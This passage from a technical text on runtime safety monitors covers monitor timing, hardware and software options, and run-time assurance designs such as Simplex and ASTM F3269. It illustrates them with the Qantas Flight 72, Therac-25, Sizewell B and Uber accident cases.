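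Suppose the landing aid's position suddenly jumps 40 metres to one side. The monitor needs up to 60 milliseconds to collect three samples, and perhaps another 100 to disconnect the aid. If the pilot then takes 3 seconds to react and the aircraft takes 4 seconds to start climbing away, the total is about 7.2 seconds, in which the aircraft covers 430 metres.

But the aid works until the aircraft is 150 metres, or 2.5 seconds, from the runway. If the jump happens in the last 430 metres, the pilot can't break off the approach before reaching the runway, so the monitor can't meet the requirement as written. The designer could switch the aid off earlier, automate the climb, or show that a pilot in clear daylight is already steering by eye at that distance. The 3 seconds allowed for the pilot to react may also be too short, since Boeing assumed the same figure for MCAS and the Lion Air crew took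 longer.

When a fault develops slowly, most of the detection time passes before the error reaches the threshold. A position error that grows by 2 metres per second takes 10 seconds to reach a 20-metre threshold, so the 40 milliseconds for persistence add little. Lowering the threshold would save far more time than shortening the persistence period, but it would cause more false alarms.

The device that responds can also be too slow. On the A300, a limiter reduces how far the rudder can move as the aircraft speeds up. In a 2004 letter, the NTSB reported that between 165 and 220 knots the limiter could keep up with airspeed changes of about 2.4 knots per second, which is enough for normal flying. During the Flight 903 upset, the airspeed rose from 190 to 220 knots in 3 seconds, about four times as fast as the limiter could follow.

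### The Learmonth accident

The Airbus A330 flying Qantas Flight 72 from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 had range checks, parity bits, a three-way comparison, a rate limit and a persistence rule. False data passed all of them and twice caused the aircraft to pitch nose-down.

Three air data inertial reference units supplied the A330's flight computers with airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements. At 04:40 UTC, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, among its correct data. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably been combining the value of one quantity with the label of another.

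The spike values matched the altitude data. In an altitude message, two of the binary digits for 37,000 feet represent 32,768 and 4,096 feet. In an angle-of-attack message, the same two digits represent 45 and 5.625 degrees, which add up to the 50.625 degrees recorded in the spikes. The match was clearest for Mach number, where 88% of the spikes corresponded exactly to the altitude at that moment. The ATSB never found out what triggered the fault.

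The unit's range check could not have caught the angle-of-attack spikes, because 50.6 degrees was within its limits. The mix-up between values and labels probably happened after that check anyway. The unit added the parity bit even later, so the parity was correct for a message that was already wrong. A checksum covering both value and label, calculated as soon as the unit had worked out the value, should have exposed the mix-up.

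That left the three primary flight control computers, which compared the angles of attack from the three units every 40 milliseconds. If one unit's value differed from the median by more than a threshold for over a second, the computers rejected its air data for the rest of the flight.

For most quantities, the computers then used the median. For angle of attack, after the trouble on the 1991 test flight, Airbus had them use the average of sensors 1 and 2, which are on opposite sides of the aircraft. If either sensor strayed too far from the median, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds, which Airbus considered the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. When the hold ended, the computers had to accept one new average before they could start another hold. They did not limit that sample's rate of change or check it against the median.

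Simulations by Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down as follows:

1. A spike on sensor 1 started a hold, and the computers went on using 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ended within a second, too soon for the computers to reject unit 1.
3. Another spike was present when the hold ended, 1.2 seconds after the first had begun. The computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and got 26.
4. Two automatic protections responded to the apparent high angle of attack and together moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down.

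The rate limit was meant to keep sudden jumps from reaching the controls, but the system had already accepted the false value, so the limit prolonged the error by slowing the return to the true one. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. A bigger spike might have done less harm, because an average above 30 degrees would have disabled one of the two protections.

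The aircraft pitched nose-down to 8.4 degrees and threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

Each flight control computer also had two channels that checked each other. Different teams had written the channels' software, but from the same specification, so both channels accepted the spike. They disagreed only because they had sampled it at slightly different moments, and by the time computer 1 gave up control of the elevators, the aircraft had already pitched down. Computer 2 took over with the same algorithm and was in control during the second pitch-down. Littlewood and Rushby see the accident as a sign that sensor data processing can be a single point of failure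 in an otherwise diverse system.

Airbus's safety assessment had identified the risk of a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but it listed only one cause, two units being wrong at the same time. Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. Its engineers knew that a flight might have a few spikes, but neither Airbus nor the unit's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, had seen a unit produce them repeatedly. The ATSB believes that a systematic study of every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, especially at the transitions between modes, would probably have revealed the gap.

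Testing with random faults might easily have missed it. The same unit had produced spikes for about 30 minutes on a flight in 2006 with no reported effect on the flight path, presumably because no two spikes came at the wrong interval. Flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and that rate is within the certification limit for a hazardous failure.

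As a stopgap, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed signs of the fault. When the fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched the unit off after 28 seconds. On Flight 72, two minutes passed between the first spikes and the first pitch-down, but two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could have caused a pitch-down at any time, so the procedure only reduced the risk.

The permanent fix removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit if its angle of attack keeps oscillating. The ATSB notes that limiting the rate or range of each sensor's value before averaging, or comparing angle of attack with pitch, would also have prevented the problem or reduced its effect.

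Northrop Grumman tried checking the values and labels that its units sent out, but found that this interfered with the processor's fastest tasks. Instead, it tightened an existing test of the units' transmissions to count a fault after two consecutive failures instead of three. If the test finds faults on two output lines from the same part of a unit, that part now stops transmitting.

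## Hardware, software or both

Designers can build a monitor as a circuit, run it on its own computer, or run it as a program on the same computer as the function it checks. This choice affects how quickly the monitor responds, how easily engineers can change it, and which faults would disable both it and the function. Most critical machines combine several of these approaches.

### Ways to build a monitor

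A hard-wired interlock is a circuit that physically prevents a dangerous action unless a condition holds. In a radiotherapy machine, for example, a switch on a moving part can sit in series with the beam's power supply, so the beam can't start until the part is in position. No program runs, so no programming error can defeat the switch, and engineers can examine every state of the circuit. But an interlock can check only simple conditions, its contacts wear out, and changing the condition means changing the hardware. Littlewood and Rushby mention heart pacemakers and defibrillators with a purely hardware "safety core" that backs up more complex firmware.

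A watchdog timer resets a processor, or cuts off its outputs, if the program does not restart the timer before it runs out. For example, a program that should restart the timer every 10 milliseconds might have a limit of 12. A simple watchdog has only this upper limit, so it cannot detect a program stuck in a short loop that includes the restart instruction. A windowed watchdog also has a lower limit, such as 8 milliseconds, and treats an earlier restart as a fault. Both kinds need a clock separate from the processor's, because a fault that slows a shared clock also lengthens the watchdog's limits. Neither detects a wrong answer that arrives on time. dSPACE, a German company that makes prototyping computers for carmakers, combines a hardware watchdog with software watchdogs that run on the processor they check.

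Lockstep processors are two identical cores that execute the same instructions while a circuit compares their outputs. Designers often run one core a couple of clock cycles behind the other, so a brief voltage dip disturbs them at different points in the program. The comparison detects a broken transistor or a flipped bit almost immediately, but it doesn't detect software faults, because both cores run the same faulty code and get the same result.

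Programmable logic usually means a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections an engineer can configure after manufacture. A monitor on an FPGA is a circuit, so its checks can all run at once and take the same number of clock cycles every time. It doesn't depend on the function's operating system or compiler. But writing the design in a hardware language and translating it with software tools can both introduce errors. In some types of FPGA, radiation can also flip the bits that hold the configuration.

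A separate safety microcontroller is a small computer with its own memory and clock, and ideally its own power supply. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a layered design for a self-driving car with one of these at the top. Low-integrity monitors run beside the driving software and check for late messages and out-of-range values. A medium-integrity layer on each main chip monitors the hardware and operating system. The safety controller monitors the chip that controls the vehicle, and it has its own sensors and a second network through which it can steer the car. An emergency channel stops the vehicle without using any sensors. Fu and colleagues proved that the logic for switching between these modes meets five safety requirements, but only in their model of the design, not in a finished car.

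Many airliners pair a command computer, which drives a control surface, with a monitor computer that calculates the same order and cuts the output if the two disagree. Having different teams write the two programs makes a shared bug less likely, but it nearly doubles the development work. It also gives little protection against errors in a specification that both teams use, as happened on Qantas Flight 72.

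A partitioned software monitor needs the least hardware of the options because it shares a processor with the function it monitors. An operating system or hypervisor (software that divides one computer into several virtual ones) gives each program its own memory and time slots, so a crash in the function can't overwrite the monitor or use up its time. The two still share the processor, its clock, its power and the partitioning software. Fu and colleagues list a failure of this isolation as a fault and rely on processor self-tests to find it.

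| Option | Faults it catches | Common causes left | Ease of change | Typical speed | Cost of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired interlock | Any fault that leads to a forbidden state a simple sensor can detect | Power, sensor, wrong choice of condition | Poor | Microseconds to milliseconds | Low if the circuit is simple |
| Simple watchdog | A program that hangs | Clock and power, if shared | Good | Its time limit | Low |
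| Windowed watchdog | A program that hangs or runs too fast | Clock and power, if shared | Good | Its time limit | Low |
| Lockstep processors | Random faults in the cores | Software, compiler, requirements, sensors | Good, as only the software changes | A few clock cycles | Mostly borne by the chip maker |
| Programmable logic | Breaches of the rules built into it | Sensors, requirements, power | Moderate | Microseconds or less | Moderate to high |
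| Safety microcontroller | Breaches of the rules programmed into it | Sensors, requirements, perhaps compiler | Good | Milliseconds | Moderate |
| Command and monitor computers | Hardware faults and many software faults | Requirements, sensors | Poor, with two programs to change | Tens of milliseconds | High |
| Partitioned software monitor | Software faults in the function | Processor, clock, power, operating system, compiler | Good | The next time slot | Moderate, plus proof of the partitioning |

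A monitor's location also limits what it can observe. Gautham (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, distinguishes data monitors, which watch sensor and actuator signals, from network monitors, which look for message delays and protocol errors. Functional monitors follow the controller's internal variables and memory, so they usually have to share hardware with the controller, while the other two types can sit outside it.

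The landing aid's monitor needs only the aid's output and a satellite fix, so it can run on a separate processor. The comparison takes too much arithmetic for a simple interlock. If the monitor shared a processor with the level C network, the partitioning would have to meet level A too. A separate microcontroller is a better choice, with a relay to disconnect the aid and a windowed watchdog in case the monitor itself hangs.

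### The E-Gas concept

Carmakers combine several of these options in the E-Gas concept, which a working group of German manufacturers standardised for engine control. In a car with an electronic throttle, a computer reads the accelerator pedal and opens the throttle, so a fault in the computer could make the car surge forward.

*Method and arrangement for the mutual monitoring of control units* (Bauer, 2003), a patent assigned to the car-parts maker Bosch, describes the concept's three levels in detail. Level 1 is the engine-control software and basic checks of its inputs and outputs. Level 2, a second program on the same processor, checks level 1's results, especially those that determine engine power. Level 3 checks the processor and the level 2 program with the help of a separate monitoring module.

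Suppose the driver is barely pressing the pedal, so the engine should produce at most 50 newton-metres of torque, but a bug in level 1 opens the throttle far enough for 200. Level 2 reads the pedal separately, calculates the 50 newton-metre limit and estimates the actual torque from other measurements. When the estimate exceeds the limit, level 2 switches off the circuit that drives the throttle, and a spring returns the throttle to a nearly closed position.

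Now suppose the processor is faulty and computes that 200 is less than 50. Level 2 would miss the fault because it runs on the same processor. To catch it, the monitoring module regularly sends the processor a question that selects a set of test data. The level 2 program runs on that data, and the processor sends back the result. If the answer is wrong, the module shuts off the throttle circuit through its own line. The module needs only the correct answer to each question, not any information about engines. A plain watchdog might miss this fault, since a processor that can no longer compare numbers may still restart a timer on time.

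The questions test whether the processor runs level 2 correctly. If an engineer gave level 2 the wrong torque limit, the processor would still answer every question correctly. Levels 1 and 2 also depend on the same pedal. Designers therefore fit the pedal with two sensors that have separate power supplies and convert pedal position to voltage differently. A short circuit between the sensors produces a pair of voltages that no pedal position could give.

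nvdungx, in *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's guide to the scheme, lists 17 guidelines for developers. One is to test the shut-off paths in every driving cycle, meaning each time someone uses the car. Otherwise a switch that has stuck closed could go unnoticed for years, until the day a monitor tries to open it. Another is to make sure that the shut-off paths still work if the supply voltage drifts.

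Bauer proposed saving the cost of the monitoring module by having two control units, such as those for the engine and the brakes, check each other. Each could shut off the other's outputs. This arrangement makes the units less separate, because each check depends on a second complex computer and on the link between them.

In a safety manual for a family of microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2023) suggests using the three levels for other machines too, provided that the scheme suits the machine's time limits and surroundings. It leaves the choice of external monitoring device to the designer and warns that different programs on one chip can fail together. The scheme also requires that shutting off the output be safe. The landing aid meets that condition in clear daylight, but its level 2 would need another source of position data, because a second program can't recalculate the runway's position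 from the image as easily as it can recalculate a torque limit from the pedal.

### Therac-25

The designers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, replaced hardware protection with software checks. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, using lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

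The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The great danger was the strong beam reaching a patient with the wrong equipment in place. The Therac-20, an earlier model, guarded against this with independent circuits that monitored the beam and with mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of that hardware on the Therac-25, since the computer could do the monitoring.

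One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from code for an older machine. Several tasks ran concurrently and shared variables without proper synchronisation, so the result could depend on which task reached a variable first. In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam settings stayed at X-ray strength because the task setting them did not detect the edit. Two patients there received overdoses this way in March and April 1986.

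A different bug caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the turntable's position only when a one-byte variable was not zero. Another part of the program added 1 to that variable on every pass instead of setting it to a fixed value. A byte can hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong place.

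Leveson and Turner found that the Therac-20 had the same software error that caused the Tyler accidents, but its interlocks limited the consequences and it injured nobody. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use a Therac-20 kept blowing fuses and tripping breakers when they entered treatments in unusual ways. A physicist there later traced the problem to the bug. The comparison is strong evidence for the interlocks, because the two machines had the same fault but different protection. The Chicago trips also show how an interlock can hide a fault. If AECL had collected and investigated reports of them, someone might have found the bug before the Tyler accidents.

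AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either number. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small position switch, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. It then claimed that a modified switch had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

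The radiation detectors should have revealed an overdose as it happened, but they failed too. Leveson and Turner explain that the unspread beam overwhelmed them, so they indicated a low dose. Like the roll-rate check on Flight 903, they gave a false result in extreme conditions, when accuracy mattered most.

In 1987 AECL added a sensor and interlock for the turntable, and a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too intense. The circuit works whatever caused the excess radiation, including bugs that nobody has found. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, wrote afterwards that the agency couldn't be certain all the software problems were gone, but was confident the added safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

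Leveson and Turner advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and to treat all the software in a machine as one component that can fail. The Therac-25 had interlocks that cut its power after a hardware malfunction, but they didn't help when the hardware worked and the software controlled it incorrectly. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces hardware backups in aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and often controls those that remain. A hardware interlock that can't act unless software allows it loses its main advantage, which is independence from that software.

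### Sizewell B

The designers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that opened in 1995, used both kinds of protection. The primary protection system runs on computers, with about 100,000 lines of code, and the secondary system is hard-wired. Each can shut the reactor down by itself. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reports that the operators can't override a shutdown during the first 30 minutes of an emergency.

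*Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) explains that each system has four channels, any two of which can trigger a protective action. A single channel therefore can't block a shutdown by failing silently or cause one by raising a false alarm. If each channel failed to respond to 1 emergency in 1,000, and the failures were independent, three or more would fail together in about 4 emergencies in a billion.

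That figure applies only to faults that affect the channels separately, such as broken components. The four primary channels run the same software, so a bug that stops one can stop all of them. The safety case therefore required only that the whole primary system fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system protects against such a bug because it contains no software.

The primary system is complex because it does far more than shut down the reactor. It covers every fault the plant's designers planned for, tests its own hardware and manages its spare channels. The secondary system does much less. Littlewood and Rushby think its simplicity might support a claim that it has no design faults. A regulator could reasonably accept high confidence in that claim, but not certainty. They do not consider broken components, which can disable either system but which engineers understand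 better than design faults.

Both kinds of system have drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues, writing for a committee that advised Britain's nuclear regulators, took seriously the view that simple hard-wired equipment spares engineers from worrying about design faults. But they noted that computers allow more sophisticated monitoring and frequent self-tests, and that software never wears out. Software was also usually cheaper to build, although British experience showed that proving it safe to the regulator could be very expensive. In a parliamentary answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister said that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator use the software until it had an acceptable safety case.

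Either system can shut the reactor down, so a false alarm in either one is enough to shut it down. A power station can tolerate this because an unnecessary shutdown mainly means lost electricity generation.

British regulators still look for this kind of separation. For the UK EPR, a later French design, the company had to add a non-computerised safety system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists proof of that system's diversity from the computer-based systems among the issues to settle before construction. For the Chinese-designed UK HPR1000, the company seeking approval found that one computer platform fell significantly short of the requirements for the highest safety class, and it planned work to correct the shortfalls. ONR accepted the plan and judged that a hardware-based secondary system gave adequate diversity.

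### Monitors generated from specifications

When a monitor must be a program, engineers can generate it instead of writing it by hand. They state the safety property in a formal language, in which every expression has one exact meaning, and a tool translates it into a monitor. This removes many opportunities for coding errors such as the Therac-25's overflowing byte.

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive and Unobtrusive Unit) is one such tool. He and Schumann (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Unmanned Aerospace Systems with Neural Network Components*, used it to monitor a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft in a simulator. One rule requires the aircraft's speed to stay between 0 and 5 metres per second while it taxis under the network's control. Other rules use temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. For example, the network's estimate of the aircraft's heading may leave its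 allowed range for less than 2 seconds at a time, and no more than three such lapses may occur in 20 seconds. When an important rule fails, R2U2 can operate a switch that puts a simpler component in charge.

A formal rule can still be the wrong rule. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, give this one, in which *he* is the heading error:

> □((|he| > 10°) U[0 s, 9 s] (|he| ≤ 8°))

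The box means "at every moment", and U means that the left-hand condition must hold until the right-hand one does, which must happen within 9 seconds. The rule is meant to raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds. Read strictly, it also fails as soon as the error is 9 degrees, because neither condition is then true. An aircraft turning back from 12 degrees to 7 passes through 9, so the monitor would raise an alarm during a normal correction. A rule closer to the intended one would require the error to fall to 8 degrees or less within 9 seconds whenever it exceeds 10. A tool would translate either rule correctly, so engineers have to test the rules against recorded behaviour as well as prove that the translation is correct.

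RTLola, from computer scientists in Saarbrücken, Germany, and Copilot, from NASA and its contractors, use streams instead. A stream is a series of values over time, and an engineer defines new streams from existing ones. For the landing aid, one stream could be the difference between the aid's sideways position and the satellite position. Another could count consecutive samples in which this difference exceeds 20 metres, resetting to zero when it doesn't. The monitor would act when the count reached three. Copilot turns such definitions into C programs with fixed memory use and predictable running times. RTLola can translate them into FPGA designs, and the German Aerospace Center has used it on experimental drones.

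R2U2 can also run on an FPGA, as Geist, Rozier and Schumann showed in 2014. One reason to use an FPGA is to avoid disturbing the function being monitored. A new program on a busy processor can delay the existing ones, as Northrop Grumman found with its air data units, and the manufacturer may have to repeat its timing tests. An FPGA can read the messages on a data bus without using any of the processor's time. It can also evaluate many rules at once, each in a known number of clock cycles.

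Speed matters less for the landing aid. He and his colleagues typically run R2U2 either once or ten times a second, and an ordinary microcontroller can easily compare two positions 50 times a second. An FPGA would be worthwhile if the monitor had to check many signals or if the manufacturer couldn't change software that a regulator had already approved. Either way, the translation tool could introduce errors, so the certifier will want evidence that the tool is sound or that someone has checked its output.

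### Faults in chips that run neural networks

The landing aid's network also creates a hardware problem, because memory faults can flip bits in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Networks usually run on graphics processors or similar accelerators, which hold millions of weights in memory. The effect of a flipped bit depends greatly on which bit it is. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Many accelerators store weights as 8-bit integers, which limits the damage, but one flip can still turn 10 into −118.

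A bit flip during a calculation usually spoils only one image, so the monitor, which requires three exceedances in a row, would ignore it. A flip in a stored weight affects every image until the computer reloads the network, and could shift the estimated position by a steady amount that looks plausible.

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto cut the accuracy of an image classifier from about 80% to under 1% by flipping a single well-chosen bit in a graphics processor's memory. They flipped it by accessing the memory in a rapid pattern that disturbed neighbouring cells. They were attacking the chip deliberately and chose a damaging bit, so the result describes a bad case, not a typical one.

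Data centres give a rough idea of how often such faults occur naturally. In its 2024 report on training the Llama 3 language model, Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. With about 16,000 processors running, that is roughly 3 interruptions per 10 million processor-hours. This rate exceeds the customary limit for a hazardous failure condition, and it includes only the cases Meta noticed. Most wrong results in an aircraft would be harmless, but cosmic radiation, which can cause them, is stronger at altitude. Designers therefore probably can't leave these faults out of a safety calculation.

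The usual defence for memory is an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits with each word so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. This code doesn't protect the arithmetic circuits. Running two accelerators in lockstep would protect them, but it would double the cost and power.

A check that needs less computation tests the multiplications of matrices, or tables of numbers, that take up most of a network's running time. The column totals of the product should equal the column totals of the first matrix multiplied by the second matrix. For two matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes a billion steps and the check takes only a few million. Because the chip rounds its results, the designer has to allow a small difference, so the check can miss small errors. It also can't detect a weight that was already wrong when the multiplication began, so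 the computer needs a separate checksum of the stored weights.

None of these methods detects the error when a healthy chip runs a network that misidentifies a taxiway as the runway. The position monitor can catch both that error and a dangerous bit flip, because it compares the result with other evidence, whatever the cause of the error. The chip's own tests are still useful because they can find a damaged weight while the aircraft is on the ground, before anyone relies on the aid.

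### An independence checklist

To decide whether a monitor is independent, engineers go through everything it shares with the function and ask what a single fault there would do. Assessors of car software look for this work. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, includes analyses of dependent failures in the software architecture among the documents they review. For the landing aid, the checklist might look like this:

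| Shared item | A fault that could defeat both | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The aid uses the satellite fix to decide where to look for the runway, so a bad fix misleads both | Keep the monitor's satellite receiver out of the aid's calculations |
| Power | A drifting supply voltage corrupts both computers | Give the monitor its own supply, and use a relay that disconnects the aid when the monitor loses power |
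| Clock | A slow clock delays the aid's positions and stretches the monitor's time limits | Give the monitor its own oscillator |
| Memory | A bug in the aid overwrites the monitor's 20-metre threshold | Use separate memory, and protect the threshold with a checksum |
| Compiler | The same compiler error mistranslates a calculation in both programs | Use different compilers, or check the monitor's machine code |
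| Requirements | Both measure position from the start of the paving, on a runway where the landing zone begins further along | Derive the monitor's property from the hazard analysis, and have pilots review it |
| People | One engineer confuses left and right in both programs | Use different developers and reviewers, and have different technicians install the equipment |

Engineers can settle most of the first five rows by inspecting circuit diagrams, memory maps and build records. The rows on requirements and people are harder to settle, because two teams can make the same mistake even when they work separately. Littlewood and Rushby point out that some situations are intrinsically difficult, so separately developed programs tend to fail on the same ones. A monitor that does a different and simpler job from the function is more likely to avoid these shared failures than a second program that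 does the same job.

The checklist also has to cover everything between the monitor and its protective response. On G-VATL, the backup low-fuel signal came from separate units, but the warning computer never passed it on.

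## Responding to an alarm

When a monitor detects a dangerous failure, it can warn a person, shut the function down, hand over to a redundant unit, or switch to a simpler fallback that keeps the machine operating. The right choice depends on how long the machine can go without the function and on what else can take over in that time.

### When each response is safe

A warning is the least disruptive response, and a false one usually takes only a moment's attention. But a warning protects people only if someone notices it, understands it and has time to act. A warning could have given the crew of G-VATL hours to act, but the Lion Air pilots responded to MCAS more slowly than Boeing had assumed.

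Shutting down a function is safe if the machine is harmless without it, as a radiotherapy machine is with its beam off. Occasionally this is true even of an aircraft. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a German study of cargo delivery by small unmanned aircraft over unpopulated land. If the aircraft crosses a set boundary, the monitor ends the flight so that the aircraft can't reach a populated area. Shutting down is harder to do safely in a car, which needs distance to stop and can be a hazard if it stops in a fast lane.

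Handing over to a redundant unit preserves full performance. This works well when a part breaks, because two units seldom break at the same moment, but it doesn't protect against design faults that both units share, as on Qantas Flight 72. It also doesn't work if the spare is faulty, as it probably was on G-VATL.

A fallback is a simpler function that does the same job, usually less well. It suits machines that can't just stop and functions that engineers can't fully verify. The designer has to build and verify this second function and decide exactly when to switch to it.

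### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a design for making that switch safely. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, Seto and others proposed the name in 1998, and Lui Sha used the design for aircraft in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

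Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove that a fast one is. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and then check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final result is therefore correct even if the fast program is faulty. Checking 1,000 items takes only 999 comparisons, while sorting them with bubble sort, Sha's example of a slow program, can take about 500,000.

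Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a particular steering command is correct. Simplex tests something easier, which is whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command:

1. The complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command.
2. The switching logic predicts what state the machine would be in after carrying it out.
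3. The logic checks whether the simple controller, which engineers have verified, could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one.
5. If it couldn't, the logic rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

The system can therefore tolerate any mistake by the complex controller from which the simple one can recover. The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover, before the machine is in danger.

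Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and works well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which were simple and, after more than 25 years in service, well understood. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

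In the Simplex design, the complex controller can operate only in states from which the fallback controller can recover, so a weak fallback restricts the machine to cautious behavior. Engineers have since adapted Simplex to perception and built safety filters that adjust dangerous commands instead of rejecting them.

Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex controller must not corrupt the simple one or the switching logic. The simple controller must always run on time. It must also work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could happen. If both controllers share a processor, the first two properties depend on the partitioning.

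### The parts in ASTM F3269

Engineers use the term run-time assurance for designs like this, in which a trusted monitor and fallback limit the behaviour of an untrusted function. Aviation has a standard for them, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The American standards organisation ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind but allows its use on crewed ones.

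F3269 calls the untrusted function the complex function. Four trusted parts surround it:

| Part | What it does | Equivalent for the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes only validated data to the other parts | A check of the satellite position against the aircraft's speed, heading and altitude |
| Safety monitor | Watches the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both, and selects which output to use | The comparison between the aid's position and the satellite position |
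| Switch | Passes on the one output that the monitor selected | The relay that disconnects the aid |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | The pilot, who breaks off the approach |

Under the standard, a person can serve as the recovery function, as in the last row. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the 2021 edition, describe an example with two layers of recovery. If a learned autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional recovery function takes over. The pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

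The four parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. In Nagarajan and colleagues' example, a level A function needs level A parts around it. This extends DO-178B's rule for monitors to the rest of the protective chain.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) also distinguishes two limits. Predefined bounds are the limits that keep the aircraft safe, and crossing one counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system. The monitor acts at an earlier limit, the trigger threshold, which leaves the recovery function enough room to keep the aircraft within those bounds.

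Finally, the designer must show that every operating point where the complex function will be in control has a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must develop it or forbid operation at that point.

ASTM published the first edition in 2017 and replaced it in 2021 with an edition it still listed as active in March 2026. One aim of the revision was to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal change to the approval. This matters for learned components because developers often retrain them.

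### Where to put the switching boundary

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with emergency braking as the fallback, the boundary is the distance at which the monitor must trigger the brakes:

> distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and a braking rate of 6 m/s², the car needs 20² ÷ 12, or 33 metres, to stop. If the monitor and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 6 metres first, so the boundary is 39 metres from the obstacle. If they take one second, the car travels 20 metres before it starts to slow, and the boundary is 53 metres from the obstacle.

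The last column of the table shows what happens if the designer sets the boundary at 39 metres but the actual delay is longer.

| Delay | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Speed at the obstacle with a 39-metre boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 6 m | 39 m | Stops just short |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | 53 m | 13 m/s |
| 1.3 s | 26 m | 59 m | 15 m/s |

In the bottom row, a designer adds a one-second pause to the original 0.3 seconds, perhaps to confirm the alarm, and the car hits the obstacle with about 60% of its initial energy.

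A designer can allow for the longer delay by accepting lower performance. If the car's sensors can detect an obstacle only 60 metres ahead, the car can safely drive at up to 25 m/s with a 0.3-second delay, but only about 21 m/s with a one-second delay.

A Simplex switch also has to allow for the effect of the command it is checking. Suppose it runs a check ten times a second, and the complex controller outputs a command to accelerate at 3 m/s². By the next check, the car will be 2 metres closer to the obstacle and moving at 20.3 m/s. The switch should reject the command unless the obstacle is at least 42 metres away, because at 39 metres the car would be too close by the next check. This minimum must be larger to allow for errors in measuring the distance.

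### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the street at night, away from a crosswalk. Uber had built a one-second delay into the car's software (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

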